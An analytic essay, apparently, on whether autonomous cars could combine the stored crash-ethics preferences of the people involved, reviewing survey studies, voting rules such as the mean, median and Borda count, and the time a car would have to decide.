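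The last two studies were about legislation. In the fifth, 376 people gave the sacrifice a median moral rating of 70 out of 100, but their average support for legally requiring it stayed below 50, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for one legally required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that these attitudes, recorded in 2015 when the issue was new to the public, might not last.

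People's purchases are a poor guide to their moral views. Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* describes two hypothetical car models. Of the deaths related to the first model, 80% are cyclists and 20% are the car's passengers. The second model has the reverse proportions. Buyers would presumably prefer the first model, but that wouldn't show that they think cyclists' lives matter less.

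Storing a preference also differs from buying a car. Nadia's record would be one of several in any crash, so a generous answer would put her at less risk than a generous car would. A selfish answer would be free unless somebody charged for it. The purchase figures could therefore understate or overstate how generous people's stored preferences would be. The question about legislation is probably a better guide, because it also concerns a rule for everyone's car. Support for that rule was lukewarm.

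### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner tested how much people's moral preferences depend on their position in a crash. They randomly assigned each participant to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Participants then saw sketches of a car that could not stop in time, and had 15 seconds to choose whether to sacrifice whoever was inside it or whoever was on the road. Two of the four experiments put one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two put one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers.

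The table shows how far apart the groups' answers were, measured by Cohen's w, which is unrelated to the occupant weight. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

| Experiment | Participants | Larger group | Pedestrians and passengers | Pedestrians and observers | Passengers and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 325 | Pedestrians | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1b | 365 | Pedestrians | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
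| 2a | 312 | Passengers | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 2b | 388 | Passengers | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

People in the pedestrian role were always the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the passenger role the least. Observers' answers were closer to the pedestrians' when there were more pedestrians, and closer to the passengers' in experiment 2b, where there were more passengers. This makes sense if observers mostly want to save the larger group, because their answers would then differ most from those of people imagining themselves in the smaller group.

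But most people in the passenger role would still sacrifice the passenger to save a larger group of pedestrians, and most in the pedestrian role would sacrifice the pedestrian to save several passengers. Disagreement between people in different roles was most awkward when one life was at stake on each side. In that case, most pedestrians and observers in experiment 2b would sacrifice the passenger, but most passengers would not.

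Even the observers' view is hard to reconcile with Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. The results may differ because one study surveyed Germans and the other Americans, or because choosing which of two people dies is different from approving of a sacrifice. The difference matters when setting a default for people with no recorded preferences, because the German answers suggest an occupant weight below 0.5 and the American answers suggest a weight of at least 0.5.

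### How people weigh a risk of injury

The scenarios so far made death certain, but De Melo, Marsella and Gratch varied the danger in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*. The participants, Americans recruited online, programmed their own simulated car either to hit a wall, endangering themselves, or to hit five pedestrians.

In one experiment, 276 people faced every combination of a 10%, 50% or 90% risk of serious injury to themselves and to the pedestrians. They were more willing to hit the wall when their own risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. Both effects were large. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation a factor explains once the others are set aside, was 0.33 for the participants' own risk and 0.28 for the pedestrians' risk.

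Another 111 people stated how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before they would switch to the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. An occupant weight can produce the same pattern. If each of the five pedestrians faces the stated risk, the formula sends the car into the wall once that risk exceeds the driver's risk times w / (5(1 - w)). At w = 0.5, the multiplier is one fifth, so a driver facing a 50% risk should switch once each pedestrian's risk passes 10%.

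The formula fails a simpler test, though. When 94 people faced risks that were equal on both sides, they became less willing to hit the wall as the shared risk rose from 10% to 90%. With a fixed occupant weight, the level of risk should make no difference, because it multiplies both losses by the same amount. The effect was small (0.047), but it suggests that some people would accept a modest danger for strangers and refuse a grave one, a preference that can't be stored as one number. A form could ask about low and high risks separately, though it would be longer.

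People's answers also depended on what they thought others had done. In a final experiment with 200 people, where the driver's risk was always 90%, some participants learned that choosing the wall was common and others that it was rare. The first group chose it more often (partial eta squared 0.059). Many in the second group still chose the wall, which counts against Gogoll and Müller's prediction that everyone would end up with a selfish setting. But nobody was in danger, so the experiment is weak evidence about how long people would stay generous on real roads. If the effect carries over to stored preferences, publishing a running average of everyone's records could change what people store.

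### The Moral Machine's forced choices

The Moral Machine has collected by far the most answers, and its data also trained the 2017 voting system. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the website saw a car that was about to crash and clicked on the better of two outcomes. For example, staying on course might kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

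Each session contained 13 dilemmas. The software varied nine features: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car swerved. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features.

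The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. Countries fell into three broad clusters that differed, for example, in how strongly they favoured the young, but all three had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. Respondents' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference.

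The survey comes closer to measuring moral judgement than self-interest, because it never told respondents that they or their relatives were involved in the crash. It also left out much of the uncertainty a real car would face, since every death was certain and it was always clear who was a child and who was a doctor. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative of their countries' populations.

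The survey also gave people no way to say that a feature should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered in a study of 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. When a separate group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did.

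Awad and colleagues pointed out in a reply that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had already tried a different wording, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

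The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had adjusted a slider for each feature, whose midpoint meant equal treatment. Users still favoured the young but wanted cars to ignore social status, even though their earlier choices had favoured high-status characters. Each slider started at the position the software had inferred from those choices, which may have kept some answers close to that position.

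This dispute matters a great deal for a preference vector with entries for age or status, but less for the occupant weight, because equal treatment of passengers and pedestrians was the most common answer under both methods. That result is reasonable evidence that w = 0.5 reflects many people's impartial judgement. It doesn't show that 0.5 is right, and one of the survey's creators warned in Behavioral Scientist that people's reported preferences may not make for wise or just policy.

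### Whether people give the same answer twice

A stored preference might be years old when a car retrieves it, so it should reflect more than a passing mood. The Moral Machine can't show whether people stick to their answers, because a user was extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether somebody should sacrifice one person to save five. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Of the ratings, 49% changed, though often only slightly, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

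Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. This is closer to a crash choice, because both options are actions and somebody loses either way. The two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated some pairs of patients. Across both studies, people changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study, they nearly always chose the same patient when the pair was uncontroversial. People changed their answers more often when they found a comparison difficult or took longer to decide.

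Boerstler and colleagues also found that statistical models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions about the same person. This is a problem for preference vectors because a computer would have to infer the weights from answers like these. Someone who filled in the form on Tuesday could get a different vector than if they had filled it in on Friday.

Unstable preferences are more likely to change the result when few people vote. Suppose three people in a crash are split two to one, and each had a 14% chance of giving the opposite answer on another day. If those chances are independent, the majority would have gone the other way about 23% of the time. In a national vote, changes in opposite directions would mostly cancel out. The calculation is only illustrative, because the 14% comes from dilemmas that were not about cars. Still, it suggests that people should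 answer more than once before a car relies on their stored preferences.

Some changes of mind are welcome. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong distinguish arbitrary changes from those people make for a reason, and cite experiments in which participants revised a moral judgement after hearing a good argument against it. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes moral reasoning about crashes as a combination of quick intuition and slower deliberation. Mayer and colleagues' 15-second limit leaves little time for deliberation, but somebody filling in a form at home could spend an evening on it and talk to other people first.

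A reflective answer may still go out of date. Awad and colleagues expect that preferences could change once driverless cars start making these choices and the victims are identifiable people. A record should therefore be easy to revise, and perhaps expire after a few years. But frequent revision would let people change their answers to suit their latest travel habits.

### Why a change of role need not be dishonest

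The perspective study gives some evidence that a person who stores 0.9 as a passenger and 0.1 as a pedestrian can be sincere in both answers. In a further experiment, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian and to say whether a car should kill five passengers to save that pedestrian.

About a third of the participants answered directly. The others used a method that hid their individual answers. They saw the statement about the car next to an unrelated one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the statements, or else with both or neither. Nobody could tell what a particular person thought about the car, but knowing that about 15.8% of Germans are born in those months made it possible to estimate the share of the whole group that agreed.

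The estimate was 40.1% for the hidden answers and 41.0% for the direct ones. If people had been hiding their selfishness, the hidden answers should have been more selfish. The method can detect such concealment. In a study early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94.5% of people said they washed their hands properly when asked directly, but the estimate from hidden answers was 78.1%. So the participants' generosity was probably sincere. The experiment doesn't show that people would still answer sincerely if a false answer could save their lives, so deliberate misreporting remains a concern.

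A person's answer can depend on their role for at least two honest reasons. One is that different roles draw attention to different facts. A pedestrian may think about never having agreed to the car's risks, while a passenger may think about being strapped into a machine he can't steer. Both considerations are relevant, and either person might have overlooked the other's.

The other reason is that a person may believe, as a matter of principle, that everyone is entitled to give their own life some extra weight. Nadia could believe this and give occupants a high weight when she is in the taxi and a low one when she is on the pavement. She would be inconsistent only if she denied other people the same entitlement. One way to find out what people would accept in either role is to run experiments in which they choose without knowing which role they will have.

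Sincere answers can still be biased, which is a problem for the scheme. If the record is meant to capture impartial judgements, it is unclear why the car should consult the people in the crash instead of observers, who have less at stake. If it is meant to capture each person's interest in surviving, the car hardly needs a record, because it can assume that nearly everybody wants to live.

A defender of stored preferences can answer that people differ in how much they would give up for others. In the experiment above, 41% of those who answered directly would have the car kill five passengers to save their own lives, and 59% would not. A car's sensors can't detect which view a pedestrian holds, so the car would need a stored record of it, with a separate entry for the person's own life. An occupant weight applies to every pedestrian, so someone who stored a high one because she would die to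 save five passengers would also be asking the car to sacrifice the stranger next to her.

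## Turning different preferences into one decision

Even if everyone involved in a crash has stored a sincere and stable preference, the car still needs an aggregation rule to turn those preferences into one manoeuvre. Several rules seem fair, but they can lead to different manoeuvres in the same situation.

### Majority, mean and median

In the crash with one occupant and two pedestrians, the car goes straight if the combined occupant weight is above 0.4 and swerves if it is below. Suppose the occupant has stored 0.9 and each pedestrian has stored 0.35.

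Under a majority vote, the car uses each person's record to work out which manoeuvre they would choose, then takes the one with more votes. The other two rules combine the weights directly. The mean is the sum of the weights divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle weight when they are put in order.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Occupant for straight, both pedestrians for swerving | 2 to 1 | Swerve |
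| Mean | (0.9 + 0.35 + 0.35) / 3 | 0.53 | Straight |
| Median | Middle of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.9 | 0.35 | Swerve |

With two manoeuvres and an odd number of people, the majority and the median always give the same decision, because the middle weight is on the same side of the threshold as most of the weights. Unlike these rules, the mean depends on how far each weight is from the threshold. Here the pedestrians' weights are just below 0.4, while the occupant's is far above it.

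Using the mean weight gives the same decision as adding up everybody's weighted losses. With the occupant's weight, the weighted loss is 0.06 for going straight and 0.81 for swerving, so the occupant prefers going straight by 0.75. With each pedestrian's weight, it is 0.39 for going straight and 0.315 for swerving, so each pedestrian prefers swerving by 0.075. The occupant's preference is therefore five times as strong as the two pedestrians' preferences combined.

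A general argument for adding up preferences like this comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites. Suppose a group's preferences over risky options obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem does not determine how much weight each member should get or how to measure their utilities on a common scale.

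The choice of scale can decide who gets hurt. If the pedestrians had each stored 0.3, the mean would be 0.5 and the car would go straight. The form could instead have asked how many occupants' deaths are as bad as one pedestrian's death, which expresses the same judgement as a ratio. A weight of 0.9 would become 0.11 and a weight of 0.3 would become 2.33, so the mean of the three answers would be 1.59. On this scale the car swerves above 1.5, so it would now hit the wall even though nobody's views have changed. The median gives the same decision on both forms, because rewording the question doesn't change whose answer is in the middle.

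When the number of people is even, the median may not be unique. If an occupant stored 0.9 and the only pedestrian stored 0.1, every number in between is a median. The usual convention is to take the halfway point, 0.5, which here is also the mean, so the result again depends on the scale.

### When majority votes go round in a circle

A vote between two manoeuvres produces either a winner or a tie. With three, a majority may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, which is called a Condorcet cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on combining people's judgements of language models, notes that such a cycle can occur even when every individual's preferences are consistent.

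People who differ only in their occupant weight can't produce a cycle. As the weight rises, a person may switch to a manoeuvre that is safer for the occupants, but will never switch back. So for any two manoeuvres, the person with the median weight agrees with everybody whose weight is higher or with everybody whose weight is lower, and together they form a majority. If the number of people is odd, the majority votes reproduce the median person's ranking.

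Cycles become possible when the records distinguish more kinds of victim. In this invented example, a car can go straight and hit a pedestrian who has stepped out against the signal, swerve left into a wall and endanger its occupant, or swerve right and hit a cyclist. Each manoeuvre has a 50% chance of killing the person it endangers and is safe for the other two. The table shows how much weight each of the three people gives to each death.

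| Voter | Occupant's death | Pedestrian's death | Cyclist's death | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Right, straight, left |
| Pedestrian | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Left, right, straight |
| Cyclist | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Straight, left, right |

All three put themselves first, then rank the other two. The occupant thinks pedestrians deserve more protection than cyclists. The pedestrian thinks whoever brings a car should bear its risks before a cyclist does, and the cyclist blames the pedestrian for ignoring the signal. By two votes to one, they prefer swerving right to going straight, going straight to swerving left, and swerving left to swerving right.

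A vote for first choices ends in a tie, because each manoeuvre gets one vote. The programmers could have the car compare two manoeuvres and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on the order of comparison. If the car starts with straight and left, straight wins and then loses to right, which endangers the cyclist. If it starts with left and right, left wins and then loses to straight, which endangers the pedestrian.

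If three people were each equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. This is only a rough guide because real preferences aren't random, but a rule for crashes should specify how to decide when a cycle occurs.

One answer is a lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe "maximal lotteries", which choose each option with a probability based on the sizes of the majorities. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the cycle above, all the majorities are the same size, so each manoeuvre gets a probability of one third and each person has a one-in-six chance of dying. This seems fairer than letting a programmer's choice of order decide, although some people may dislike a car that chooses at random.

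The mean avoids cycles because it gives every manoeuvre a score. Here, the average weight on each person's death is one third, so the three manoeuvres tie. If one were even slightly less dangerous, the car would take it.

The median works less well with several weights. Suppose one person cared only about occupants, another only about pedestrians and the third only about cyclists. The median of each weight would be zero, so all manoeuvres would score the same, even if one halved the risk to everybody.

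### A voting system with 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu and colleagues use the mean in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, their four-step design for a car that follows society's moral preferences.

The first is to ask people which of two crash outcomes is better. The questions came from the Moral Machine, where 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons. The system describes each outcome by 23 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they were crossing legally. Twenty each count one type of victim, such as girls, female doctors or dogs, and the last is the total number of victims.

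In the second step, a computer learns a preference vector β for each voter, which contains the weight the voter gives to each feature of an outcome. It treats people's answers as slightly random. A voter's score for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, plus a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The voter prefers an outcome with features x to one with features z with probability Φ(β · (x - z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The computer finds the β that makes the voter's actual answers most likely.

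The woman in the earlier example, who would rather sacrifice pedestrians, had weights of +3 and -1. Her score for two pedestrian deaths was 2 points higher than her score for one passenger death, which gives her a 97.7% probability of sparing the passenger under the model. Her score for five pedestrian deaths was 1 point lower than for the passenger's, which gives her an 84.1% probability of sacrificing the passenger.

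The third step is to average all the vectors. Noothigattu and colleagues do this in advance because a car has only a split second in an emergency and can't run 1.3 million models. They prove that the average gives scores closer to the mean of the voters' scores than any other single vector would. Averaging the woman's weights with those of the man who would rather sacrifice passengers (-3 and -1) gives 0 and -1. Their opposite views about pedestrians cancel out, so the combined vector only minimises deaths.

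In the fourth step, the car uses the average vector to score the available outcomes and selects the highest-scoring one. It does this only when there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

This procedure doesn't give everybody exactly equal influence. The model represents more predictable choices with larger weights, so somebody whose answers follow a clear pattern affects the average more than somebody whose answers are erratic. That might be reasonable if erratic answers mean the person is indifferent, but they could also come from somebody who found the questions hard and thought carefully about each one.

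Noothigattu and colleagues then tested how often the average vector gives the same winner as a full vote. For the full vote they used the Borda count, which gives an option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. With ten options, first place is worth nine points and last place is worth none. Running all 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they estimated the result by drawing voters at random and generating a ranking from each one's model. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods gave the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

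These figures measure how closely the summary matches the vote, not whether the result is morally correct, so a summary of a prejudiced electorate could score just as well. They also don't show that the models captured the voters' real views, because both methods relied on the same learned vectors. Each voter gave about 14 answers, which is not many for estimating 23 weights. In a separate test with 20 artificial voters and 20 features, the learned vectors led to the right winner 74.6% of the time after 30 questions per voter and 88.2% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that many of the errors cancel out in the full electorate, and that later methods, which also use data from other voters to model each voter, predict people's answers more accurately.

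### Why many voting rules accept the same winner

People have invented dozens of voting rules. In Noothigattu and colleagues' model, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under any of them that treats all voters alike and is both monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, an option can't go from winning to losing because some voters moved it up their rankings. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so if every voter swapped two options, the result would swap them too.

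The argument is easiest to follow with two manoeuvres. Suppose 60 voters prefer to swerve and 40 prefer to go straight, but some rule chooses going straight and rejects swerving. If 20 of the 60 then switch to going straight, that manoeuvre gains support, so a monotonic rule must still choose it. But the vote is now 60 to 40 for going straight, which is the original vote with the names swapped. A neutral rule must therefore reject going straight, because it rejected the manoeuvre with 60 votes before. So a rule that is both monotonic and neutral can't reject the manoeuvre with more support.

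With more manoeuvres, the argument depends on the model. The average vector represents an imaginary electorate whose scores for each manoeuvre follow the same bell curve around that manoeuvre's average. If swerving has a higher average than going straight, any complete ranking that puts swerving above going straight is at least as common as the same ranking with those two swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues call this "swap-dominance". The argument about the surplus voters then applies to each such pair of rankings.

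The result covers the Borda count, plurality voting (which counts only first choices) and several other well-known rules. It would save a regulator from choosing between them, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too much.

The theorem doesn't apply to a crash rule that deliberately breaks neutrality. A law could tell cars to stay in their lane unless a large majority wants them to swerve, perhaps because other drivers can predict a car that stays in its lane. Many people would find that sensible.

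The other is that the agreement comes from the model, not from the voters. The imaginary electorate can't have cycles, as real ones can, because the averaging has already reduced everybody to small variations on a single typical voter. In a deeply divided population, hardly anyone may resemble that voter. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising such a population with a mixture of several typical voters, but they note that the theorem would no longer apply and that they don't know how best to combine the mixture.

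### Two families of rules

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extended this result by replacing swap-dominance with two weaker definitions of when one option is better than another. Under pairwise-majority dominance, an option is better if at least as many voters prefer it as prefer the other. Under position dominance, an option is better if at least as many voters rank it first as rank the other first, and the same holds for the top two, the top three, and so on down the list.

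The two ideas can conflict. In one of their examples, recast here as a crash involving eleven people, the votes are as follows.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Straight | Left | Right |
| 2 | Left | Straight | Right |
| 3 | Left | Right | Straight |
| 2 | Right | Straight | Left |

Going straight beats each of the other manoeuvres by six votes to five. But five people rank swerving left first and nine rank it in their top two, compared with four and eight for going straight. A designer who cares about majorities would make the car go straight, and one who cares about how highly people rank each manoeuvre would make it swerve left.

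Voting rules differ in the same way. If there are no cycles, eight well-known rules accept exactly the options that no other option beats in a pairwise vote. These include the Kemeny rule, which finds the ranking that disagrees least with the voters, and the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. The Borda count and similar points systems instead choose by position, as long as one option is at least as good as every other by that standard. In the table, swerving left gets 14 Borda points and going straight gets 12.

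Fioravanti and colleagues show that when majority preferences form a cycle, seven of the eight rules in the majority family can accept one option while rejecting another that a majority prefers to it. The exception is the Schwartz rule, which accepts the smallest group of options that nothing outside the group beats. In the cycle with the cyclist, it would accept all three manoeuvres, which fairly describes the disagreement but doesn't determine which one the car should choose.

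Fioravanti and colleagues then prove that both families of rules give the same result if voters' scores come from any of several common probability distributions, including the bell curve. They think this helps designers, who could justify a decision by citing the attractive properties of many rules at once. As before, though, the agreement depends on the model. The eleven people in the table disagree about what a good compromise would be, and fitting a bell curve to their votes would only hide that disagreement.

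Fioravanti and colleagues also want rules to be stable, meaning that removing some of the losing options shouldn't change the winner. The Borda count can fail this test when it uses people's actual rankings, which matters for a car because its software might consider several nearly identical paths. In the crash with one occupant and two pedestrians, swerving gets two Borda points and going straight gets one. If the software also lists two slight variations on going straight, which everybody ranks just below the original, swerving gets three points from each pedestrian and none from the occupant, for a total of six. Going straight gets two from each pedestrian and three from the occupant, for a total of seven, so it wins even though nobody's opinion has changed.

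Scoring manoeuvres with an average vector avoids this problem, because a manoeuvre's score doesn't depend on which others are on the list. A pairwise vote between two manoeuvres doesn't depend on the others either.

### Learning each person's weights before combining them

Noothigattu and colleagues learn a vector for each voter and then average the vectors. An alternative is to fit a single vector to everybody's pooled answers, which is close to how developers usually train language models on people's judgements. Pooling is simpler, but the result can contradict a preference that everybody shares.

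*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a broad class of fitting methods. Its counterexample has three options and a near-copy of each. Every voter prefers the near-copy of the third option to the original, yet the fitted vector ranks the original higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. If two options have almost the same features, ranking that pair correctly does little to improve the overall fit, so the method may rank it wrongly in order to fit the other comparisons better.

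Averaging separate vectors can't cause this failure, because if every voter's vector gives one manoeuvre a higher score than another, the average does too. The average can still go against the majority, as it did when the weights were 0.9, 0.35 and 0.35.

Ge and colleagues also looked for a rule that produces a single vector while respecting unanimous preferences, and majority preferences whenever some vector can match them all. Their rule first counts how many other options each option beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the option with the most wins among those that some vector could put there, and never placing an option above another that everybody prefers. The rule has to use information about unanimity as well as majorities because, as they proved, no rule based only on which option wins each majority vote can always respect unanimous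 preferences if its result must be a single vector.

A vector can't produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three options that differ in only one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A vector can put them in ascending or descending order but can't put the middle one first. The paper's method adds a separate correction to each option's score, and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the unanimous and majority preferences. If the preferences form cycles, it drops enough majority preferences to break them, but no unanimous ones.

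The corrections exist only for options in the data, so they would not help in a crash the data doesn't cover. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method to try to make the vector as good as possible without corrections. On a dataset with separate judgements from each person, it violated unanimous and majority preferences 16.12% less often than the standard pooled method.

All this matters mostly for a system that represents society at large, because it has to summarise the preferences of millions of people before the options are known. A car that uses only the preferences of the people in the crash doesn't need a single vector, because the possible manoeuvres are already known and each of the three people's vectors can be used to cast a vote on them directly.

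Society's preferences are much easier to collect than each individual's. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that, under its model, one pairwise question per voter is enough to identify the average preference vector of a large population. With two questions each, a researcher could recover the whole distribution of views, which would allow rules other than the mean, such as one that avoids outcomes some people find terrible. But neither survey would reveal what any particular person thinks, so a car couldn't use either one to combine the preferences of three specific people.

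### Three voters instead of a million

Like changes of mind, errors in the learned records do more damage in a small electorate. In Noothigattu and colleagues' tests with artificial voters and ten features, asking each voter 30 questions led to the right winner 84.3% of the time with 20 voters and 89.3% with 40. They didn't test three voters, but the result would presumably be worse. Asking more questions helps. In a related project they mention, a few dozen people connected with a Pittsburgh food charity voted on where donations should go. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These people knew and cared about the charity, and it may be harder to get every road user to answer 100 questions about crashes.

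Ties are also much more common in small groups. If four people are each equally likely to favour either of two manoeuvres, they split evenly 37.5% of the time. With 1,303,778 people, they do so about 0.07% of the time, and practically never if opinion leans even slightly one way. When one occupant and one pedestrian disagree, a majority vote always ties. As Noothigattu and colleagues note, no rule that always produces a single winner can treat all voters and all options alike. To break a tie, the car must favour somebody, favour a manoeuvre such as staying in lane, or choose at random.

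Because so few people are involved in a crash, each vote has far more power than it would in a large electorate. In a crash with three people, each person's vote is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which would be half the time if their views were random. Under the mean, someone who stores 0.9 instead of 0.5 raises the combined weight by 0.13 in a group of three, but by only about 0.0000003 in an electorate of 1.3 million. Supporters of the scheme may welcome this, since the point was to give people at risk a real say. But it also makes a careless answer more dangerous and gives people more reason to think about which answer would suit them.

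A small electorate is also less predictable. Suppose 60% of a country would want the car to swerve in a given crash. A national vote would make it swerve every time. If the car instead followed the majority of three people drawn at random from that country, it would swerve only about 65% of the time. In the other 35% of identical crashes, it would go against the national majority because of who happened to be there. A bereaved family might find that hard to accept, although a defender of the smaller vote could reply that different people are entitled to reach different decisions about their own lives.

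When only the people in the crash can vote, the size of a group counts twice, once as harm and once as votes. This is probably the most serious difference from a national electorate, where the number of people on a bus affects only the estimate of harm. The same double counting arose when a parent voted for three children, but it affects any large group.

Suppose a driverless bus is carrying 40 passengers, who have each stored 0.7, and the only person outside is a cyclist who has stored 0.2. Going straight would kill the cyclist with probability 0.9. Swerving would give each passenger a 2% chance of dying, or 0.8 expected deaths in total. Swerving is therefore slightly better if all lives count equally.

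| Who gets how many votes | Mean occupant weight | Loss if straight | Loss if swerving | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.55 | Straight |
| One vote for the passengers together, one for the cyclist | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| Votes in proportion to each person's risk | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 | Swerve |

With one vote per person, the passengers can impose a 90% risk of death on the cyclist to spare themselves a 2% risk each. A majority vote or the median would give the same result. The formula already counts all 40 passengers as potential victims, so giving each of them an equal vote counts their number a second time. This weakens the argument that equal votes are democratic and that a passenger's right to a say shouldn't shrink because 39 other people boarded the same bus.

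Giving each side one vote would solve the problem here, but the sides could be hard to define if the crash also involved another car and a group of children on the pavement. Weighting votes by risk avoids that difficulty. It also fits the best reason for consulting only the people in the crash, that they face more risk than everybody else. Harsanyi's theorem allows this approach because it doesn't specify the weights. But each person's influence would then depend on the car's risk estimates, so an error in those estimates would distort both the calculated harms and the weight of each vote.

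## Whether a car could collect and combine preferences in time

All these rules assume that the car already has everyone's record and a risk estimate for each manoeuvre. Before it could combine the preferences and steer in a real emergency, the car would have to detect the people at risk, link each of them to a stored preference, retrieve those preferences and predict the injuries each manoeuvre would cause.

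### How long the car has

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second. It can usually start braking as soon as it detects the danger, regardless of anyone's stored preferences, so only the decision to swerve has to wait for the car to collect and combine them.

Suppose the car brakes while it waits for the preferences, then uses all its grip to steer. Suppose also that its tyres can slow it, or push it sideways, at 5 metres per second squared, which is roughly what a wet road allows. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) uses the same figure for braking. Moving two metres sideways then takes about 0.9 seconds, so the car must decide at least that long before impact.

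| Speed | Distance to the person ahead | Time left to decide on swerving | Impact speed if the car only brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 0.18 s | 26 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 18 m | 0.74 s | 13 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 22 m | 0.12 s | 60 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 30 m | 0.63 s | 50 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 40 m | 1.42 s | 35 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the car has a choice only if the person is between about 12 and 19 metres away. It can't steer round someone nearer in time, and it can stop before reaching someone further away. At either speed, the car has more time when less is at stake, because it can slow down more before the impact. In the most dangerous cases, it has a few tenths of a second at most. The real limits are tighter, since brakes and steering take time to respond.

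Simulations of real crashes also suggest that tenths of a second matter. In *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reconstructed 200 collisions between cars and let software take over at different moments in the last second. The software chose the combination of steering, braking and accelerating that would injure the drivers least. The most advanced version avoided 55.5% of the crashes if it took over 500 milliseconds before impact. It reduced injury severity by 64.1% if it took over at 400 milliseconds, 29.0% at 300 and 9.1% at 200. At 100 milliseconds, there was almost no benefit. Waiting a tenth of a second for a stranger's record could therefore remove more than half of the benefit.

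### Detecting people and finding their records

Detecting people is fast. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that warns pedestrians about approaching traffic at a New York junction. It combines street cameras with small radio tags that pedestrians carry. The table converts the system's average delays into the distance a car would travel at 50 km/h.

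| Task | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track people in a video frame, using the largest model | 14 ms | 0.2 m |
| Receive a message by Wi-Fi | 7 ms | 0.1 m |
| Receive a message by 5G | 39 ms | 0.5 m |
| Receive a message by LTE (4G) | 46 ms | 0.6 m |
| Wait for the next position reading, one tag in use | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
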